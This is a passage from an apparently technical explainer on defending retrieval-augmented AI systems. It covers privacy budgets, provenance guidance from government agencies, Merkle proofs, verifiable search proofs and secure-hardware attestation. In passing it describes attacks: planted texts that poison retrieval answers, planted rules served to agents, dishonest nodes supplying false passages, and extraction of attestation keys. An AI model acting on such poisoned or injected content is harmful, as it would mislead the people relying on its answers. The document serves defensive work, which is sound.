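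Including one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. The definition directly limits membership inference. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so if δ is 0, an attacker who thought the freight company was equally likely to be in the database or not could become at most 52.5% sure from one answer.

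Suppose the bank lets outsiders ask how many of its borrowers missed a payment. One borrower can change the true count by at most 1. To achieve ε = 0.1, the bank can add random noise, typically around 10 in either direction. If the true count is 412, the bank might report 405 or 423, which is close enough to be useful but hides whether any one borrower missed a payment.

The protection weakens with repetition. A user who asks the same question 100 times and averages the replies cancels most of the noise and is left with an error of around 1. The basic composition rule describes this by adding up the ε of every answer:

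ε_total = 0.1 + 0.1 + … + 0.1 = 100 × 0.1 = 10

The δ values add up in the same way. At ε = 10 the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, and the attacker who started at even odds could in principle become 99.995% sure. Basic composition gives the worst case. A more advanced rule lowers the total ε for these 100 queries to about 5.9 but adds one in 100,000 to δ. Even then, the factor can exceed 300.

An owner who relies on differential privacy therefore has to set a total privacy budget and stop answering when users have used it up. Separate budgets for each user fail if users share their answers. A database that answers questions all day would use up a fixed budget quickly.

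Noise is also harder to add to documents than to counts. A count of 405 instead of 412 is still informative, but a loan memo with random words in it may not be. Palanisamy and colleagues describe systems that add noise to retrieval scores or embeddings instead. *DP2-RAG* (2026) says existing methods of this kind make RAG much less useful, and proposes adding noise to the search ranking and again to the text that replaces the fetched passages.

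### Synthetic records that anyone can reuse

The owner can use the privacy budget once instead of drawing on it for every query. LlamaIndex's *Retrieving Privacy-Safe Documents Over A Network*, a demonstration from March 2024, again uses Alex, Beth and Bob, the invented users of its federated network. This time Beth and Bob hold private medical records, which they replace with synthetic ones before opening their nodes to Alex.

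The demonstration used a dataset of 1,200 descriptions of symptoms, each labelled with one of 24 diseases. A language model received a few private examples at a time and wrote new descriptions of the same disease. Software added noise to the model's choice of each next word, so no single patient's record could influence the text much. The two nodes then served only the synthetic descriptions.

With the stronger noise setting, ε for the whole synthetic dataset was 1.3. It stays at 1.3 however many times Alex queries that dataset, because nothing computed from the synthetic records alone can reveal more about the originals than those records already do. Answering 100 queries from the real records at ε = 0.1 each would have brought the total ε to 10.

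With weaker noise, ε was 15.9, the searches found the right disease more often, and the synthetic text was cleaner. But e^15.9 is about 8 million, so the mathematical guarantee was nearly worthless. LlamaIndex says ε values between 0 and 1 are generally considered quite private, and even its setting with stronger noise is slightly above that range.

The guarantee covers one record at a time, so a patient with five records in the collection has weaker protection. It also covers only the finished synthetic dataset. The demonstration's code sends the private examples to a model run by OpenAI, so if the records were real, OpenAI would receive patients' symptoms. An owner of confidential records would have to run the model on its own machines.

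Synthetic records work well for questions about patterns, such as which symptoms usually accompany migraine or how often haulage firms miss payments before they fail. But to find out whether a particular freight company has missed a payment, the bank's analyst has to search the real loan file, whose protection depends on permission checks and limits on what each user can extract.

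## Proving where data came from: the 2025 government guidance and the methods it relies on

When the bank's platform fetches an article from the news node, the encrypted connection shows which server sent it, but not who wrote it or whether anyone changed it before it reached the server. On 22 May 2025, six government agencies published advice on tracing and protecting the data that AI systems use. They were the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the advice, but nobody has to follow it.

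### What the agencies recommend

In NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the agencies tell organisations to record where their data came from and what path it took through the AI system. They want this provenance record kept in a signed, append-only database, where people can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. Anyone who revises a dataset should sign the new version. An organisation that takes data from somebody else should also do the following:

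- Inspect the data for false or malicious content before taking it in, and sign the inspected copy.
- Consider requiring a formal certificate from the supplier that the data contains nothing known to be compromised.
- Store the data in a signed database and verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, stop and audit the whole database.
- Monitor the system for tampering and for drift, which is a gradual change in the data that makes a model less accurate.

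A supplier can only certify what it knows on the day it signs, so a news node would need a new certificate for each day's articles.

The agencies' advice works well against one attack they describe. Some large training datasets are lists of web addresses, not copies of the pages. When the owner of an address lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and put something else there. The agencies say that an attacker could sometimes gain control of enough of a dataset to carry out this attack for as little as $60. If the dataset's curator publishes a hash of each item, a user can discard every item that no longer matches. This check works only for items that are supposed to stay the same.

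The agencies suggest using speed to distinguish drift from poisoning, since slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This rule would probably fail on a news node. Zou and colleagues' planted texts changed the answers to the chosen questions and to none of 1,000 others, so overall accuracy would hardly have moved. A real insolvency would change the coverage of the freight company overnight and could be mistaken for an attack.

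The agencies wrote mainly about training data, which an organisation collects in advance. Their advice suits the bank's loan files, which the bank also copies and indexes in advance. The advice is harder to apply to a connector, because the platform fetches each passage while the analyst waits.

### Newer guidance and the EU AI Act

Two documents from May 2026 deal with connectors more directly. CISA (2026) announced the first, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), on 1 May with partners from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies recommend a trusted registry of third-party components and a list of approved tools and versions, which the organisation should verify regularly. They also recommend that AI agents take account of how trustworthy each data source is and show where the key parts of an answer came from. Organisations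 are told to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the analyst's question because it requires confidential loan files.

The NSA released the other document, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), on 20 May. It points out that MCP relies on the encrypted connection and has no way of its own to check that a message is unaltered. The NSA suggests adding a digital signature and an expiry time to each message, so that an attacker can't change it or resend an old one. It also recommends treating every tool's output as untrusted, even if the organisation has vetted the tool. A signature on a message from the news node would show that the node sent it, but not who wrote the article inside.

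Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The Act describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data, which doesn't obviously include a forged article that a platform fetches after training. Article 15 also covers inputs designed to make a model err, and a regulator could treat the forged article as such an input.

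The duty doesn't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but that entry wouldn't cover the freight loan because the analyst is assessing a company.

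### Signatures and Merkle trees

To sign an article, a newspaper needs a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to everyone. It computes the article's hash and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the article. The platform also has to know that the public key belongs to the newspaper, so the agencies recommend certificate authorities, organisations that verify who owns a key. The agencies also recommend newer types of signature that a quantum computer couldn't forge.

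A signature stays valid even if the newspaper retracts the article. The node can use a Merkle tree to show that an article is in the current version of a database. The tree combines the hashes of all the articles into a single hash called the root.

Suppose the node has four articles. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses numbers from 0 to 99. The combination of two hashes is the last two digits of 3 times the left one plus 7 times the right one.

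| Part of the tree | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | | 61 |
| Article 2 | | 24 |
| Article 3 | | 85 |
| Article 4 | | 39 |
| Articles 1 and 2 | 3 × 61 + 7 × 24 = 351 | 51 |
| Articles 3 and 4 | 3 × 85 + 7 × 39 = 528 | 28 |
| Root | 3 × 51 + 7 × 28 = 349 | 49 |

The node signs the root, 49, together with the date, and publishes it. When the platform's search returns article 3, the check goes like this:

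1. The node sends article 3 and the two hashes that the platform can't compute itself: 39 for article 4, and 51 for articles 1 and 2.
2. The platform computes the hash of article 3 and gets 85.
3. It combines 85 with 39 and gets 28.
4. It combines 51 with 28 and gets 49, which matches the signed root.

If somebody altered article 3 and its hash became 12, step 3 would give 9, step 4 would give 16, and the platform would reject the article. A forger could easily make an altered article match a two-digit hash, so a real tree uses a method such as SHA-256.

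The check needs very little data even for a large collection, because each extra hash doubles the number of articles the tree can hold. For the 2.68 million passages of Natural Questions, the node would send 22 hashes, or about 700 bytes.

The node could still cheat by showing the bank one root and everyone else another. If the node has to publish its roots in a public append-only log, customers can detect this by comparing them. The date on the root shows whether the node is serving an old version.

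None of this shows that an article is true or harmless. If a contributor submits a forged report of the freight company's insolvency, the news node will include it in the tree and sign the root, and every check will succeed. Context7's planted rules would also have passed, because Context7 did serve them. A signature from the newspaper itself is more useful because it would prevent the node, or anyone who broke into it, from inventing an article under the newspaper's name. It wouldn't help if the newspaper had made a mistake or lost its private key. Similarly, according to the 2025 guidance, content credentials (signed records of a media file's origin and edits) give context for judging a file but can't establish that it is true.

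The signature also has to cover the text the platform receives. A node usually returns a passage, so each passage needs its own place in the tree. In a federation like LlamaIndex's, a node's own model summarises the documents first, so the platform receives new text that no newspaper has signed.

### Proving that the search was honest

A node can publish a correct root and still omit the insolvency article from its reply, perhaps because the freight company is an advertiser. It might also cut its searches short to save money. In either case, every article it does return will have a valid Merkle proof. To rule out both, the bank needs evidence that the node ran the agreed search on the whole published index.

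A zero-knowledge proof lets the node show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. As in private retrieval, the node first publishes a short digest called a commitment, in this case of its index. For each question, it records every step of the search, including which passages it looked at and how far each was from the question. It then converts this record into equations that hold only if every step followed the rules, and derives a short proof from them. The bank checks the proof against the commitment.

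This is difficult for the most common search method, HNSW, which links each passage to similar ones and moves from link to link towards the question. Each step depends on the one before, but these proofs need a calculation with a fixed structure. *VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using a simpler kind of search that, like Tiptoe's, examines only the nearest clusters of passages. *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) both provide proofs for HNSW itself, and *Atlas* does so by rearranging the search into a fixed number of steps.

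| System | Test collection | Time to produce one proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkRAG | 1 million embeddings of 128 numbers | 50 seconds |
| VeriRAG | 37 gigabytes of data | 96 seconds |
| Atlas | 1 million embeddings of 128 numbers | 0.8 seconds |
| Atlas | 100 million embeddings of 128 numbers | 2.0 seconds |
| Atlas | 1 million embeddings of 960 numbers | 36.7 seconds |

Atlas's lead over zkRAG is smaller than it appears in the table, because the zkRAG figure is for a single processor thread, while Atlas ran on a 96-core machine and used a less thorough search. With the same search settings and one thread each on similar processors, Atlas took 18.6 seconds to produce a proof and zkRAG took 51.5. Checking a proof is much faster, taking 3 seconds for VeriRAG and between 0.04 and 1.94 seconds for Atlas.

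The fastest results are also for image data with short embeddings. When Avramov and colleagues tested Atlas on text, a proof took 13.3 seconds. Shortening the embeddings to 128 numbers cut this to 4.3 seconds but lowered the answers' quality scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100. Such delays might be acceptable for one important search, but they would noticeably slow an agent that makes dozens.

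A bank may not need a proof for every search. With *V3DB* (2026), the node answers at once and produces a proof only if the customer challenges the answer. The bank could wait until it knew which answer the loan decision depended on, and challenge that one. The node would have to answer every question honestly, since it couldn't predict which answers the bank would challenge. However, V3DB's search is less accurate because it compares compressed embeddings. In Avramov's tests, it found the closest item for at most half of the queries. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead proves the results of a cluster search that uses the full embeddings.

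All these proofs apply to the index that the node committed to, and Avramov and colleagues leave open whether that index is fair. A node could build an HNSW index in which no link leads to the insolvency article. Every search would miss the article, yet every proof would be valid. Atlas's proof covers the embeddings but not the text, so a node could attach the wrong text to an embedding. If the embedding model is public, the bank can catch this by recomputing the embedding from the text it receives.

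The node still reads the question in all these systems, unlike in the private retrieval method of Tremblay Thibault and colleagues.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can also show which program handled the data. In a federation, it can protect the data nodes from the hub, which receives readable passages from all of them. Addison, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *C-FedRAG*, put the hub in a confidential virtual machine, a sealed environment like the one that owners on OpenMined's network can require. Before a node sends anything, it can use attestation to check what is running there. In general, attestation works like this:

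1. The processor computes a hash of the software that it loads into the sealed environment.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
3. The node checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the hub software it has approved.
4. If they match, the node sends its passages over an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed environment.

In C-FedRAG, the hub and the nodes also use certificates to verify each other, so an outsider can't pose as a node. The hub then picks the most relevant passages and a language model writes the answer, all within the sealed environment. The hub scores every passage with its own model, so a node can't get its passages selected by reporting a distance of zero, as it could in OpenMined's tutorial. A forged passage that repeats the question would probably still score well.

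Attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular program, but not that the program is free of security flaws, so someone has to inspect the code before approving its hash. It also doesn't cover the nodes, which search their collections outside the sealed environment. Palanisamy and colleagues report that combining secure hardware with searches over long embeddings is still difficult.

A later system shows how little attestation does about a dishonest node. Stripelis, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Federated Intelligence Retrieval*, also use an attested hub, but it ranks passages only by their position in each node's own list. With *i* counted from 0, a passage's score is

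1 / (60 + *i* + 1)

Every node's top passage therefore scores 1/61 and its next one 1/62, however relevant they are. The test used four nodes and gave the model eight passages, so each node supplied two. A node that returned false passages would supply a quarter of what the model reads, and the hub's attestation would still be valid.

The time this system took per question depended mostly on the model that wrote the answer. A large model on a secure graphics processor took 25 or 26 seconds. A small model on an ordinary processor took 43 or 44 seconds and was less accurate. In a third version, the small model also received an answer from an Amazon model outside the sealed environment, which raised its accuracy on medical exam questions from 39% to 57%. The nodes' passages stayed protected, but Amazon would presumably have received the question.

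Stripelis and colleagues explicitly assume that the manufacturer built the sealed environment correctly, and they leave out side-channel attacks, which reveal secrets through indirect signs such as timing. In 2018, researchers used one such attack, Foreshadow, to extract attestation keys from Intel processors. Someone with such a key can sign a false hash and make any program look like the approved one. A zero-knowledge proof takes longer to produce but doesn't depend on a chip manufacturer.

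### What platforms check at present

There is no public sign that the major AI platforms check signatures, Merkle proofs or search proofs on the passages they fetch. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that use MCP. MCP doesn't sign messages, so a platform that uses only the standard features can verify the server's address and the encrypted connection, but not the article's earlier history. The search proofs are research prototypes. Secure hardware is closer to ordinary use, since Flower Labs, where Stripelis and colleagues work, already has a service that runs language models in sealed environments.

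Researchers have also studied attacks on data sources more than ways to protect them. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers dealt mainly with planting content before the search, but only four of the 56 defence papers dealt mainly with the integrity and provenance of the collection.

Most of these methods need the node operator to cooperate, but the bank can log every tool call with a hash of the result on its own, as the NSA recommends. If the insolvency article turned out to be a forgery, the bank could search the log for the article's hash and find every answer that had used the article. In a dispute with the operator, the log would be weaker evidence than signed replies. The operator could claim that the bank had made up the entries, but it couldn't plausibly deny sending the article if it had signed the reply.
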